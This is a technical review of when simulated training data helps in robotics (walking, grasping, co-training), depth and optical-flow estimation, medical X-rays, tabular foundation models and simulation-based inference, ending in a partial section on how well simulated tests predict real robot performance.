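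Robots have often learned to walk without real training data. The four-legged robot that Kumar and colleagues trained in 2021 walked through sand and mud, and companies have since used similar methods for humanoids. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* describes how the company gave its Figure 02 robot years of simulated walking practice in a few hours. According to Figure, the policy worked on real robots "without additional tuning". The company credits domain randomization and fast torque feedback on the robot. Torque feedback presumably helps by making the real motors behave more like the ideal ones in a simulator. Figure's account doesn't include how often the robot fell.

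Humanoid robots have crossed harder terrain using policies trained only in simulation. In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), a Unitree G1 used a depth camera and its joint sensors to cross stepping stones, stairs, gaps and narrow beams. In *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (2026), a Noetix E1 crossed obstacles of three heights, separately and in mixed courses, and had to finish each attempt with a stable landing.

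| Robot and terrain | Real trials | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| G1, stepping stones | 10 | 10 |
| G1, stairs | 10 | 9 |
| G1, gaps | 10 | 9 |
| G1, beams | 10 | 9 |
| E1, single obstacles | 30 | 29 |
| E1, mixed courses | 5 | 4 |
| E1, heights outside the training range | 15 | 13 |

The G1's 37 successes in 40 trials are consistent with a true success rate of about 80% to 98%. *SSR* (2026) describes a longer run, in which an AgiBot X2 humanoid walked 1.3 kilometres through an industrial park in just over 40 minutes without a misstep. That would be about 2,600 steps at half a metre each. The robot also crossed grid flooring and movable pallets, neither of which it had encountered in training.

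A higher score in simulation doesn't always mean better walking on a real robot. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two policies for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. One of them had also learned to save energy. The other reached harder terrain in simulation but did worse on real obstacles:

| Real course | Without energy saving | With energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
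| Two platforms and a downward ramp | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Upward ramp and a platform | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Five trials per course is very few, but chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 0 against 4 only about one time in 20. On that course, the policy without energy saving also exceeded the robot's operating limits more often (14% against 1.2%). A likely explanation is that it relied on forceful movements, for which simulated motors are least accurate.

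Soft ground can also make a walking robot trained in simulation fall. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* describes a test on a gym mat six centimetres thick. The researchers trained several policies with each method, using different random starting points. All the policies trained with ordinary domain randomization fell on the mat, while all those trained with the paper's method, which disturbs the torques in the simulated joints, stayed upright. Disturbing the torques can produce some of the same effects as a floor that sinks underfoot, whereas varying a simulator's existing settings may not.

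### Handling objects with simulated data alone

The first major successes in handling objects involved rotating an object in a robot's hand, as in OpenAI's work with a block and a Rubik's cube. *COWBOY* (2026) lists several later systems, including one that used depth images to rotate objects of unfamiliar shapes, and notes that these systems were robust but could perform only that one task. Researchers have since trained broader skills in simulation, including grasping and using two arms together.

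*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the largest test of simulated data alone. Its policy, MolmoBot, was trained on demonstrations from simulated indoor scenes. The full dataset has 1.7 million demonstrations, covering two robots. Scripts chose the grasps, planned the movements and retried after failures. The simulator varied the lighting, surfaces, friction and camera positions. MolmoBot builds on a model already trained on ordinary images and text, and the team kept the image-processing part of that model fixed so that it wouldn't adapt to the look of the simulator.

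The team tested MolmoBot on a real Franka arm in four settings at two institutions. For comparison, the team also tested a version of π0.5 trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, including data from the same kind of arm. Each policy had 120 trials in which it had to pick up objects and place them as instructed.

| Policy | Robot training data | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated only | 79.2% |
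| MolmoBot-Pi0 | Simulated only | 46.5% |
| π0.5 | Real | 39.2% |

MolmoBot clearly won, but much of its 40-point lead probably comes from its design rather than the simulated data. MolmoBot-Pi0 also learned from simulated data, but it has the older design of π0, the predecessor of π0.5. It beat π0.5 by only about seven points, which could be chance in a test of this size. Comparing MolmoBot-Pi0 with π0 is a fairer test of the data, because they have the same design but π0 learned from real data. MolmoBot-Pi0 did significantly better. However, the simulated demonstrations for this arm covered only picking and placing, the skills in the test, while π0 and π0.5 had learned from a much wider range of tasks.

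The same study had much less success with doors. A policy trained only to open doors succeeded in 77.7% of simulated attempts but only two of nine attempts on a real robot. It grasped the handle in four of the nine real attempts. Hardware faults disrupted the trials, so the result may understate what the policy could do. Two successes in nine attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 60%, which is still below the simulated rate, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

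The researchers also varied the training data to see what affected how well the robot picked up objects, testing each version in 30 real trials. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 improved real performance. Increasing the types of object from 10 to 100 improved performance in simulation, but real performance soon levelled off. Adding more simulated environments made little difference. The team suspects that the pretrained image model already supplied much of the visual variety. With only 30 trials per version, a modest benefit from more variety would have been easy to miss.

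*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds simulated scenes from a video of a real one. A policy trained from scratch on data from these scenes put a real pot on a stove in 99% of attempts. Another policy stacked dishes in 100% of attempts, but it started from a version of π0.5 already trained on data from real robots, so only the pot result shows what simulated data can do alone.

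Ranawaka and colleagues also trained policies on many tasks at once, again starting from π0.5. Practice in simulation raised the policies' real-world success rate from 28% to about 46% on the tasks they had practiced. On seven other tasks, the success rate was 26% before training and 26% or 29% afterward, depending on the starting model. In a task that involved putting away a marker, a policy trained on a single layout never succeeded when the team rearranged the objects. Training on varied layouts raised the success rate to only 16%.

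### Transferring programs instead of movements

*Skill2Real* (He, Ma et al., 2026) avoids part of the gap by transferring written skills instead of a trained network. A language model that can interpret images writes short programs for the robot, using standard operations that work the same way in simulation and on the real robot. After each simulated attempt, a second model examines the exact positions of objects and explains what went wrong, but it must describe the problem in terms that would also make sense on a real robot. A third model keeps a proposed skill only if it improves results enough. The language models' weights don't change.

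The team then gave the finished skill library to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which controlled a real UR5e arm. Each method had 20 trials per task:

| Real task | Without the skill library | With the skill library |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a container | 40% | 95% |
| Sort objects | 35% | 85% |
| Arrange number cubes into an equation | 35% | 85% |
| Put an object in a drawer and close it | 0% | 50% |
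| **Average** | **27.5%** | **78.75%** |

The large gain came from simulated practice, since the model and the robot were the same in both conditions. But the robot's own software handled perception and low-level control, which account for much of the reality gap. An instruction to open the drawer before picking up the object is equally useful whatever the drawer's friction. The experiment therefore shows that knowledge of how to organize a task transfers well, but it provides less evidence about whether a robot can learn delicate movements in simulation.

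The real-robot test didn't include a policy trained on real data, so it can't show which approach is better. He and colleagues did compare Skill2Real with a system called Zetta in simulation. When they moved objects to new positions, Zetta scored 40.0% and Skill2Real scored 35.5%. They attribute Zetta's lead to tasks in narrow spaces, where a policy that turns images directly into movements can react faster than a program.

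### What simulated data adds to real data

In co-training on real and simulated demonstrations, the computer draws a simulated example with probability $w$ at each training step and a real one otherwise, so the policy minimizes

$$L = w\,L_{\text{sim}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{real}}$$

where $L_{\text{sim}}$ and $L_{\text{real}}$ are its average errors in copying the simulated and real demonstrations. The best value of $w$ depends on how much data of each kind is available.

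*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six tasks, three with a Franka arm in a kitchen and three with a Fourier GR-1 humanoid. There were 50 real demonstrations for each arm task and 20 for each humanoid task. The team used matched simulated data from scenes built to resemble the real tasks, with up to 10,000 demonstrations per task. They also used general data from existing simulated kitchen tasks, with 60,000 demonstrations for the arm and 10,000 for the humanoid.

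| Training data | Average real success |
|---|---|
| Real only | 45.3% |
| Real and general simulated | 76.8% |
| Real and matched simulated | 81.1% |
| All three | 83.2% |

Much of this improvement comes from one task, closing a cupboard door, where success rose from 10% to 100%, although just doubling the number of real demonstrations raised it to 80%. Even without that task, the average rises from 52.4% to 79.8%.

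The team tested each policy at three points in training, with 10 to 36 real trials per task each time, and reported the best of the three results. Picking the best result inflates the scores, but the inflation is usually greatest for middling success rates. Those were more common among the policies trained only on real data, so the inflation probably doesn't explain the gain.

For moving a cup with the humanoid, the best mix was 99% simulated, close to the 98% the team would have got by simply pooling its 1,000 simulated and 20 real demonstrations. Success fell from 95% to as low as 60% when the team raised the simulated share to 99.5% or 99.9%, presumably because the policy was then trained on too few real examples. A half-and-half mix also did worse than 99%. Cutting the simulated demonstrations from 1,000 to 100 lowered success with the cup to 75%, and cutting them from 10,000 to 500 on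 one of the kitchen tasks lowered success from 67% to 53%.

Simulated data also helped with situations missing from the real demonstrations. The humanoid's demonstrations mainly used one red cup. With other cups and objects, co-training raised its success rate from 10% to 80%. The kitchen arm's success rate in situations missing from its demonstrations rose from 33% to 50%.

The simulated behavior still has to suit the task. Maddukuri and colleagues taught the humanoid to pass a Rubik's cube from one hand to the other by way of the table. With 50 real demonstrations, it succeeded in 15% of attempts. Adding 1,000 matched simulated demonstrations raised that to 50%. But when they instead added general data in which the robot used only one arm, the robot tried to do the task with one arm and almost never succeeded.

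### Where the gains level off

Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, studied a single task in more detail. A robot arm had to push a T-shaped block across a table to a marked position, guided by two cameras. The team tried different mixes of real and simulated demonstrations and gave each policy 20 real trials:

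| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data only | Successes with the best co-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

With 150 real demonstrations, the policy succeeded in all 20 trials without any simulated data, so adding simulated data could not raise the success rate in this test. Mixing the two kinds of data generally worked better than training on simulated data first and real data afterward. Including even a small share of real data made a big difference.

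Trials on the real robot take time, so the team ran larger tests with a second simulator in place of the real world. It had different physics and lighting from the first, and its demonstrations came from a person instead of a planning program. The team tested each policy in 200 trials. The success rate rose with more data from the first simulator, then levelled off. With more data from the second simulator, the success rate levelled off at a higher value.

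Wei and colleagues also measured how far each policy's movements differed from demonstrations that it hadn't seen. The average squared error roughly followed

$$\text{error}\propto N_{\text{sim}}^{-0.285}\,N_{\text{target}}^{-0.587}$$

where $N_{\text{sim}}$ is the number of demonstrations from the first simulator and $N_{\text{target}}$ is the number from the stand-in for reality. Doubling $N_{\text{sim}}$ cuts the error by about 18%, while doubling $N_{\text{target}}$ cuts it by about 33%. Quadrupling the simulated data therefore helps about as much as doubling the real data would. A team with 50 real demonstrations and 2,000 simulated ones would have to choose between recording 50 more and generating 6,000 more. Generating 6,000 might well be cheaper, but the formula describes errors in copying movements, and success at the task can level off while those errors keep falling.

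The researchers suggest that simulated data mainly fills gaps in the real demonstrations. They looked at which training examples most resembled the policy's actions during a real-world attempt. Most were real, although the training set contained ten times as many simulated demonstrations as real ones. The simulated ones seemed to matter mostly in situations that the real ones had missed. Once simulation has filled those gaps, more of the same data adds little.

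Varied training data can help more than extra examples of the same situation. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared training sets for a pair of SO-101 arms, with 20 real trials per test condition. Policies trained on 100 real demonstrations averaged 37% success in unfamiliar scenes and 35% with unfamiliar objects. Replacing half of those demonstrations with simulated ones from varied scenes raised the averages to 55% and 48%. The simulated demonstrations probably helped because they covered more kinds of scene and object. Real demonstrations could have covered the same range, but collecting them would have cost more.

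### Whether physics or appearance matters more

Wei and colleagues found that accurate physics mattered more than realistic images for pushing. In their tests between two simulators, removing the remaining differences in physics raised success by 15.5 percentage points, while removing the remaining visual differences lowered it slightly. Changes in color did the least harm of all the mismatches they tried. However, an error in a block's center of mass can't be measured on the same scale as a change in color, so the comparison depends partly on how large the team made each mismatch.

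By contrast, Maddukuri and colleagues found that adjusting the simulator's physics to match the humanoid made no difference to its success with the cup, which stayed at 95%. But success fell to 70% when they used the simulator's default camera position instead of one close to the real camera's. Making the simulated videos look real helped when data was scarce. It raised success from 48% to 70% with 20 real and 20 simulated demonstrations, but with 1,000 simulated demonstrations, success was 95% either way.

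The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this disagreement. How a pushed block turns depends on its friction and center of mass, so small errors in the simulated physics change where it goes. A firmly held cup moves with the hand, so the policy mainly has to locate where to grasp it. Engineers preparing simulated data should probably start with the physics for pushing tasks and with the camera's position for picking up objects.

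### Whether good policies can tell simulation from reality

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, making the images match perfectly slightly reduced performance, which is surprising because closing a gap ought to help. The researchers think the policy had to distinguish the two worlds, since their different physics required different movements, and it couldn't do so once the images were identical.

In one test, researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from the internal activity of four co-trained policies whether the input was real or simulated. The classifiers were right every time when they read the activity just after the policy had processed its images, which isn't surprising because real and simulated images looked different. They were still right 74% to 93% of the time just before the policy chose its movement, so the policies had kept information about the input's source that they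 could have discarded.

This doesn't prove that the policies used the information, or that better policies keep more of it. The second test is stronger evidence. When the simulators had different physics, making their images identical lowered success, and adding a label identifying the simulator restored it. Making the images identical raised success when the physics was also identical. The researchers recommend including such a label in co-training.

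A co-trained policy learns from real examples as well as simulated ones, unlike a policy trained only with domain randomization. It can therefore behave differently in simulation and in the real world, and still use simulated data to learn about situations the real examples don't cover.

### Why results differ between skills

A walking policy mostly needs an accurate model of one robot. Engineers can measure that robot once and use the measurements for many floors and slopes. A policy for handling objects also has to cope with the weight, shape and friction of everything it touches. The failures on the soft mat and the real doors fit this explanation, because in both cases the forces on the robot depended heavily on something other than its own body.

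Training is also easier to automate for walking than for many tasks with objects. A simulator can reward a robot for moving forward without falling, and the robot can discover how to do it. Many tasks with objects require demonstrations. A script can produce demonstrations of picking up a rigid object, but a script for folding a shirt is much harder to write, and the simulated cloth would be less accurate. The MolmoBot team limited its data to rigid and hinged objects for this reason.

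Sensors also explain part of the difference. Walking robots often rely on joint sensors and depth readings, while many policies for handling objects use color images, which are harder to simulate. Pretrained image models have probably reduced this disadvantage, since MolmoBot worked with color cameras in real rooms that were not in its training data. However, these models can't make up for physics that the simulator leaves out, such as the stiffness of a door.

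People can operate a robot arm remotely to record demonstrations, so researchers can compare simulated and real training on the same task. Recording a humanoid's balance this way is much harder, and none of the walking results above include a policy trained on real data. Those results show that simulation is good enough for walking on many surfaces, but not that it is better than real practice.

### Successes that may be a selected sample

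Published results probably make simulation-trained robots look more reliable than they are. A team that fails to get a robot walking is less likely to publish, and a company can choose which video to release. In all the studies above, the developers tested their own systems and usually chose the terrain or the objects.

Some reports measure success only in simulation. *Watch Your Step* (2026) reports success rates of 83% to 85% for a simulated humanoid and includes videos of the real robot crossing a 0.55-metre gap and climbing 18 steps. *Booster Lab* (2026) shows snapshots of a humanoid running on gravel and walking on a grass slope. The videos and snapshots show that the robots can do these things, but not how often they fail.

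Selective publication is more misleading when tests are small. Suppose ten teams each build a robot with a true success rate of 70%, and each runs ten trials. There is about an 80% chance that at least one team will see nine or more successes. If only teams with such results publish, readers will think the method works at least 90% of the time. The MolmoBot comparison is less vulnerable to this bias because it used 120 trials per policy, ran at two institutions, and appeared alongside the poor results with doors.

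## When does simulated data help outside robotics?

The models in this section only make predictions, from an image, a table or a set of measurements, so their errors don't compound as a robot's do. But the simulated examples still have to resemble real ones and have the right labels.

### Depth and motion from images

A depth model estimates the distance to each point in a single photograph. Training one requires photographs with known distances, but real distance measurements are often poor. Depth sensors misread glass, methods that compare two cameras' views work poorly on blank walls, and methods that reconstruct a scene from many photographs fail when something moves. A program that renders an artificial scene can output the exact distance for every pixel, even in details as fine as individual leaves.

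For *Depth Anything V2*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024) therefore stopped using real images with measured distances. They trained a large network on 595,000 rendered images, used it to label 62 million real photographs, and then trained smaller networks on those photographs alone. They needed the photographs because rendered scenes cover too little of the world. Most of the networks they trained only on rendered images did badly on real ones, and even the best sometimes misjudged clouds and human heads, which were rare in the rendered scenes.

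The team tested the networks on 1,000 real images by asking which of two marked points was closer. Guessing would give 50%.

| Network size | Trained on rendered images only | Trained on real photographs labelled by the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 89.8% | 95.3% |
| Medium | 92.9% | 97.0% |
| Large | 96.0% | 97.1% |

The teacher, which is larger still and learned its task only from rendered images, scored 97.4%. Real photographs therefore helped the smallest network most. The team's previous model, which learned partly from real images with measured distances, scored 88.5%.

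In another experiment, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of label quality by training a network on the same real images with either the original labels or the teacher's. Accuracy was 80.2% with the original labels and 89.7% with the teacher's, so the gain came from the better labels.

On older benchmarks, the new model was no better than its predecessor, and on one it was slightly worse (86.5% against 88.2%). Yang and colleagues blame errors in the benchmarks' labels, such as wrong distances for mirrors. The new model did better on a test they designed themselves, which would be weak support for this explanation on its own, but it also scored 83.6% against its predecessor's 53.5% on a separate challenge with transparent surfaces.

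Later models still rely on rendered scenes. In *Depth Anything 3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained their teacher model only on synthetic data, using about 20 datasets where Depth Anything V2 had used five. The new teacher was more accurate than Depth Anything V2 on three real benchmarks and equal on a fourth. The largest gain was on ETH3D, where the share of pixels with roughly the right depth rose from 86.5% to 99.8%. More data explains only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison, switching to the larger collection raised average accuracy from 91.9% to 92.9%. *Pixel-Perfect Visual Geometry Estimation* (2026) describes another model trained only on synthetic depth data. On five real benchmarks, it beat all the other generative depth models it was compared with.

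Synthetic labels are less useful for absolute distance. The teacher in *Depth Anything 3* predicts only relative depth, so the team scales and shifts these predictions to fit real measurements. When the team trained a model to predict distances in metres, using the teacher's labels made edges much sharper but lowered accuracy on KITTI, a benchmark of street scenes, from 96.5% to 94.7%.

Rendered data has recently been less successful for optical flow, the task of estimating how each pixel moves between two video frames. Researchers usually train these models on artificial scenes of flying chairs and other objects, because labelling real motion pixel by pixel is nearly impossible. In *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models*, Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues (2026) assembled 8,204 real frame pairs to test such models. People had marked five points by hand in 1,000 of these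 pairs.

Across all the models, lower errors on the standard benchmarks tended to go with lower errors on real video. But among models that beat RAFT, an influential design from 2020, accuracy on real video stagnated or fell as benchmark scores improved. Two of the three benchmarks are animated films and the third shows only driving, so newer models may have become specialized to them. One high-scoring model detected motion in a still scene when only the lighting changed.

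More synthetic data didn't necessarily help. Some models had also trained on more than a million extra rendered frame pairs, but the most accurate ones on the hand-marked videos had used only the usual artificial scenes, or those plus a little more realistic data. Extra rendered frames probably add little if they repeat the same kinds of motion and lighting. *Flow-Anything* (2025) instead generates motion labels from single real photographs. When Reijalt and colleagues reran its model on KITTI, it got 5.6% of pixels wrong, against 17.0% for RAFT. The result is encouraging, although KITTI is one of the benchmarks that no longer predict progress on other real video.

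### Medical X-rays

Surgeons use X-ray images to see where bones and instruments are during an operation. Hospitals rarely label these images, but they have many CT scans, which record the body in three dimensions. A program can use a CT scan to compute the X-ray image that a machine would record from any angle. Someone marks the bones once in the scan, and the program projects the marks into every computed image.

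*Synthetic data accelerates the development of generalizable learning-based algorithms* (Gao, Killeen and colleagues, 2023) tested this method, called SyntheX, by training networks on matched real and simulated X-rays. The researchers had 366 real X-rays of the hips of six cadavers, along with CT scans of the same bodies. They worked out the camera's position for each X-ray and used the CT scans to simulate an image from the same position, so the real and simulated training sets differed only in how the images looked. Each network trained on five bodies and then had to locate points on the bones in real X-rays of the sixth.

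The team also randomly varied the training images, as in domain randomization. The mild version added noise and changed the brightness, while the strong version could also blur, distort or invert the images.

| Training images | Average error, mild variation | Average error, strong variation |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 6.90 mm | 6.46 mm |
| Realistic simulation | 7.59 mm | 6.44 mm |
| Simplified simulation | 6.83 mm | 7.18 mm |
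| Crude simulation | 8.23 mm | 10.50 mm |

Realistic simulation matched real images only with strong variation. The same variation made the crude simulation worse, probably because bones were already faint in those images. The errors include only points that the network located with high confidence, so they don't show how often it failed to find a point.

Simulation can also provide more variety than the real dataset. Gao and colleagues simulated thousands of X-rays from 20 other CT scans. The average error fell to 5.95 mm, a drop that could be chance, but the bone outlines clearly improved: their overlap with the correct outlines rose from 0.79 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The network also worked on 60 X-rays from a different machine, with an average error of 6.16 mm.

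Simulated data helped most with a prototype surgical instrument, for which the team had only 264 real images. Networks trained on real images outlined the instrument with an overlap of 0.41, while one trained on simulated images reached 0.92.

Simulation did worse at finding lung damage from COVID-19. Networks trained on simulated images found about the same share of the damage as networks trained on real images, but on average only 49% of the area they marked was correct, compared with 75% for the networks trained on real images. Software had labelled the damage in the three-dimensional scans used for simulation, while people working with software had labelled the flat X-rays used for testing. The networks trained on real X-rays had an advantage because their training labels were made in the same way as the test labels. The experiment can't separate this advantage from any effect of unrealistic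 images.

A follow-up from the same university gave a less favorable result. Rapuri, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *2D Versus 3D Diffusion for In Silico Training*, used the same 366 X-rays with a different network, and reported errors at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence required | Trained on real images | Trained on images simulated from CT scans |
|---|---|---|
| High | 4.9 mm | 7.8 mm |
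| Medium | 9.5 mm | 12.3 mm |
| Low | 18.9 mm | 17.9 mm |

Rapuri and colleagues see no clear advantage for either kind of data, which seems to overrate simulation slightly. The difference at high confidence is very uncertain, but the difference at medium confidence is larger than chance would usually produce.

Simulating additional camera angles helped more. On the most difficult body, at medium confidence, it cut the error from 11.1 to 6.0 mm. Training on the real images gave an error of 7.4 mm. The team also tried a diffusion model, a neural network trained on real X-rays to generate new ones. Additional angles gave no clear benefit with this model. The error at medium confidence was 7.6 mm without them and 10.1 mm with them, although the second figure is uncertain by more than 5 mm.

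Other medical studies report modest or mixed gains. In *Synthetically Enhanced* (2023), adding three generated chest X-rays for every real one raised a classifier's average score from 0.749 to 0.766. In *Impact of synthetic data on training a deep learning model*, simulated breast scans helped a model find more lesions when real cases were few, but the model also raised more false alarms. For surgery, engineers can avoid much of the problem of variation between patients by training a system on X-rays simulated from the patient's own scan, as in *Rapid patient-specific neural networks for intraoperative X-ray to volume registration*.

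### Tables of data

Many prediction problems come as tables. A bank, for example, may have one row per customer, with columns for income and debts and a final column for whether the customer repaid a loan. The usual method is to train a new model on each table, typically a collection of decision trees. TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2023 and extended in *Nature* in January 2025, instead uses one network trained on artificial tables. The network can then make predictions for a real table without further training.

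A program creates each artificial table in four steps:

1. Draw a random network of causes and effects.
2. Give each effect a random formula that computes it from its causes, usually with some noise.
3. Use some of the resulting values as columns, and one as the answer to predict.
4. Hide the answers in some rows.

The network receives the whole table and learns to predict the hidden answers from the visible ones. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), TabPFN trained on about 130 million such tables. Given a real table, it uses the rows with known answers to predict the missing ones.

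*Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report from the company Neuralk on its own models of this kind, gives the mathematics. The network learns to approximate

$$p(y^{*}\mid x^{*},D)=\int p(y^{*}\mid x^{*},\phi)\,p(\phi\mid D)\,d\phi$$

Here $D$ is the set of rows with known answers, $x^{*}$ is a new row and $y^{*}$ is its answer. Each $\phi$ is a process that could have produced the table. The formula averages the predictions of all these processes, weighted by how probable each one is given $D$. The prior is the program's distribution over processes, and it determines their weights before any rows are seen.

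Suppose the program makes only two kinds of table, equally often, each with one yes-or-no column. In one kind the answer always matches the column, and in the other it is decided by a coin toss. If the answer matches in three known rows, the table is eight times as likely to be the first kind, because three coin tosses would all match only one time in eight. The ideal prediction then gives the next answer a $\tfrac{8}{9}+\tfrac{1}{9}\times\tfrac{1}{2}$ probability of matching, or about 94%.

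Now suppose that in a real table, the answer is always the opposite of the column. The first row rules out the matching process, so the best prediction under this prior stays at 50%, even after a thousand rows. More real rows can't correct this because the prior leaves out the right process. A decision tree would learn the pattern from a handful of rows.

The priors used in practice are far broader, and models trained on them work well. TabArena is a public benchmark of 51 real datasets that ranks models by how often they beat one another. On November 16, 2026, Seldon, the larger of Neuralk's two freely downloadable models, ranked fourth among 109 entries, although it had trained only on artificial tables. Models of this type now rank above carefully tuned decision trees. In *TabPFN-3* (2026), TabPFN's developer Prior Labs reports that, on tables with up to a million rows and 200 columns,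 a version also trained only on artificial data beat trees that had been tuned for eight hours.

The program doesn't imitate banks or hospitals, so this is an extreme form of domain randomization. It works partly because the network receives real labelled rows whenever someone uses it.

These models still have weaknesses:

- **Patterns missing from the prior.** One of Neuralk's tests has eight columns of zeros and ones, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones is odd. No column is informative alone. Only three of the models in the test solved it, two of them Neuralk's own.
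- **Large tables.** Prior Labs has shown leading results for a million rows only with up to 200 columns. With 2,000 columns, the limit is 100,000 rows.
- **Stated uncertainty.** *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the model's confidence also comes from the prior, so the wrong prior can make it too sure or too unsure.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) concludes that no single generator is likely to cover the variety of real tables. Some developers have broadened their generators. For example, TabICL, another model of this type, is also trained on data from processes based on decision trees, which produce sudden jumps at a threshold. Other developers add real data. Real-TabPFN has the same architecture as TabPFN but is trained further on real tables, and it classifies more accurately.

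### When a simulator gives confident wrong answers

Scientists often have a simulator that computes what they would observe if an unknown quantity had a given value, but they want to infer the quantity from observations. In neural posterior estimation, they draw many values of the quantity, simulate an observation from each, and train a network to recover the value from the observation. The network outputs a range of plausible values with a probability for each, called a posterior. The method is fast after training, but it depends on the simulator being right. Scientists call a simulator misspecified if it is wrong.

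Suppose a scientist takes 100 readings of a quantity $\theta$. The simulator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each reading, and the scientist expects $\theta$ to lie within a few units of zero. The network receives the readings' average and spread. If the simulator is right, the best estimate is close to the average, with an uncertainty of about 0.1.

Now suppose the real instrument is noisier, with a standard deviation of 3. An exact calculation based on the simulator still gives an estimate close to the average, with an uncertainty of 0.1. But the typical error is about 0.3, so the calculation's 95% ranges contain the true value only about half the time.

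A neural network can do even worse. In the simulations, the spread usually stays within about 0.07 of 1. A network might learn to add a pointless correction to its estimate, equal to 0.2 times the amount by which the spread exceeds 1. In simulation, this typically changes the estimate by about 0.014, too little for training to remove reliably. On the real readings, where the spread is 3, it changes the estimate by 0.4, which is four times the stated uncertainty. The training data contain no example with a spread of 3, so the network's output there depends on chance details of training.

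The exact calculation at least fails predictably. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) explains that with enough data, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slower standard method, settles on the value that brings the simulator closest to reality, which in the example is the true $\theta$. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on software for neural inference, warns that networks can deviate from this answer.

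Experiments show the same problem. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) found that a network and MCMC gave nearly identical answers when the simulator was right and considerably different ones when it was wrong. In *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2023), when a network analyzed data that didn't fit its simulator, the Ricker model of animal populations, its posterior included values outside the range the researchers had initially allowed.

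TabPFN can also do this kind of inference, and it has the same weakness. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compared it with ordinary neural posterior estimation on a simple problem, using deliberately wrong simulators. Both methods became less accurate as the simulator got worse, though TabPFN was robust to a wider range of errors.

### Tests for a wrong simulator

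The most direct test is whether the real data look typical of the simulations. BayesFlow can check this by reducing each dataset to a few summary numbers and seeing whether the real data's summary is an outlier. In the example, a spread of 3 is about 28 standard deviations from the average simulated spread, so the test would easily detect the problem. But it would miss the problem if the network's only summary were the data's average.

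Another test is to simulate new data using the inferred values and compare the simulated data with the real data. *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference* (2023) calls this only an indirect measure, because it relies on the inference being accurate. Scientists can also compare the network's answer with one from MCMC, but standard MCMC needs a formula for the probability of the data, which many simulators don't provide.

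All three tests can miss an error that changes the data in the same way as a different value of $\theta$ would. For example, if the instrument adds 0.5 to every reading, the data look normal, and the network and MCMC agree on an estimate that is wrong by five times the stated uncertainty.

Some methods try to make the inference itself more robust. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (2022) adds an explicit model of how real observations may differ from simulated ones, and the method performed well on several deliberately wrong simulators. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) adjusts the summary of the real data before giving it to the network. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) concludes that no method fully solves the problem of a simulator with the wrong structure. In its example, a network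 could confidently underestimate the peak flooding from a rare Category 5 storm, and nobody would notice without running diagnostic tests.

### Why a real test set matters

Exact labels are valuable only if they match what the model needs to predict in the real world. A renderer's distances mean the same thing in a real room, and they are often better than a sensor's. The simulated COVID-19 labels were less useful because the people who labelled the real X-rays had marked the damage differently. In scientific inference, every simulated observation comes with the exact value that produced it, but a network trained on those values can still be wrong about data from a real instrument.

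Developers can often find such problems with fairly little real data. Yang and colleagues' depth test needed only about 2,000 pairs of points, and anyone using TabPFN can hide some known answers in a table and see how well the model predicts them. Scientists usually can't do this, because the true value is what they are trying to find. The closest substitute is to measure something whose value they already know, such as a reference sample. In the example above, this would reveal the constant error of 0.5, as long as the instrument behaves the same way with the reference sample as in the experiment.

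## How well do simulated tests predict real performance?

In several recent studies, robot policies that scored higher in simulation also tended to score higher on real robots, with correlations above 0.9. But even when the correlation is high, an engineer can choose the wrong policy. When researchers ran the same five policies in three simulators in 2026, the simulators did not all rank the same policy first. The usefulness of a correlation depends on how researchers calculate it and which policies they include.

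### Measures of agreement

Suppose an engineer tests three policies in simulation and on a real robot:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 40% |
| C | 55% | 45% |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. For $N$ policies with real scores $R_i$ and simulated scores $S_i$, it is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2\,\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

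where $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ are the averages. The real scores differ from their average by 15, −5 and −10 points, and the simulated scores by 18.3, −11.7 and −6.7. This gives $400/\sqrt{350\times 516.7}\approx 0.94$.

The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the policies. If $d_i$ is the difference between a policy's real rank and its simulated rank, and there are no ties, then

$$\rho_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

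B and C each move by one place, so the result is $1-12/24=0.5$.

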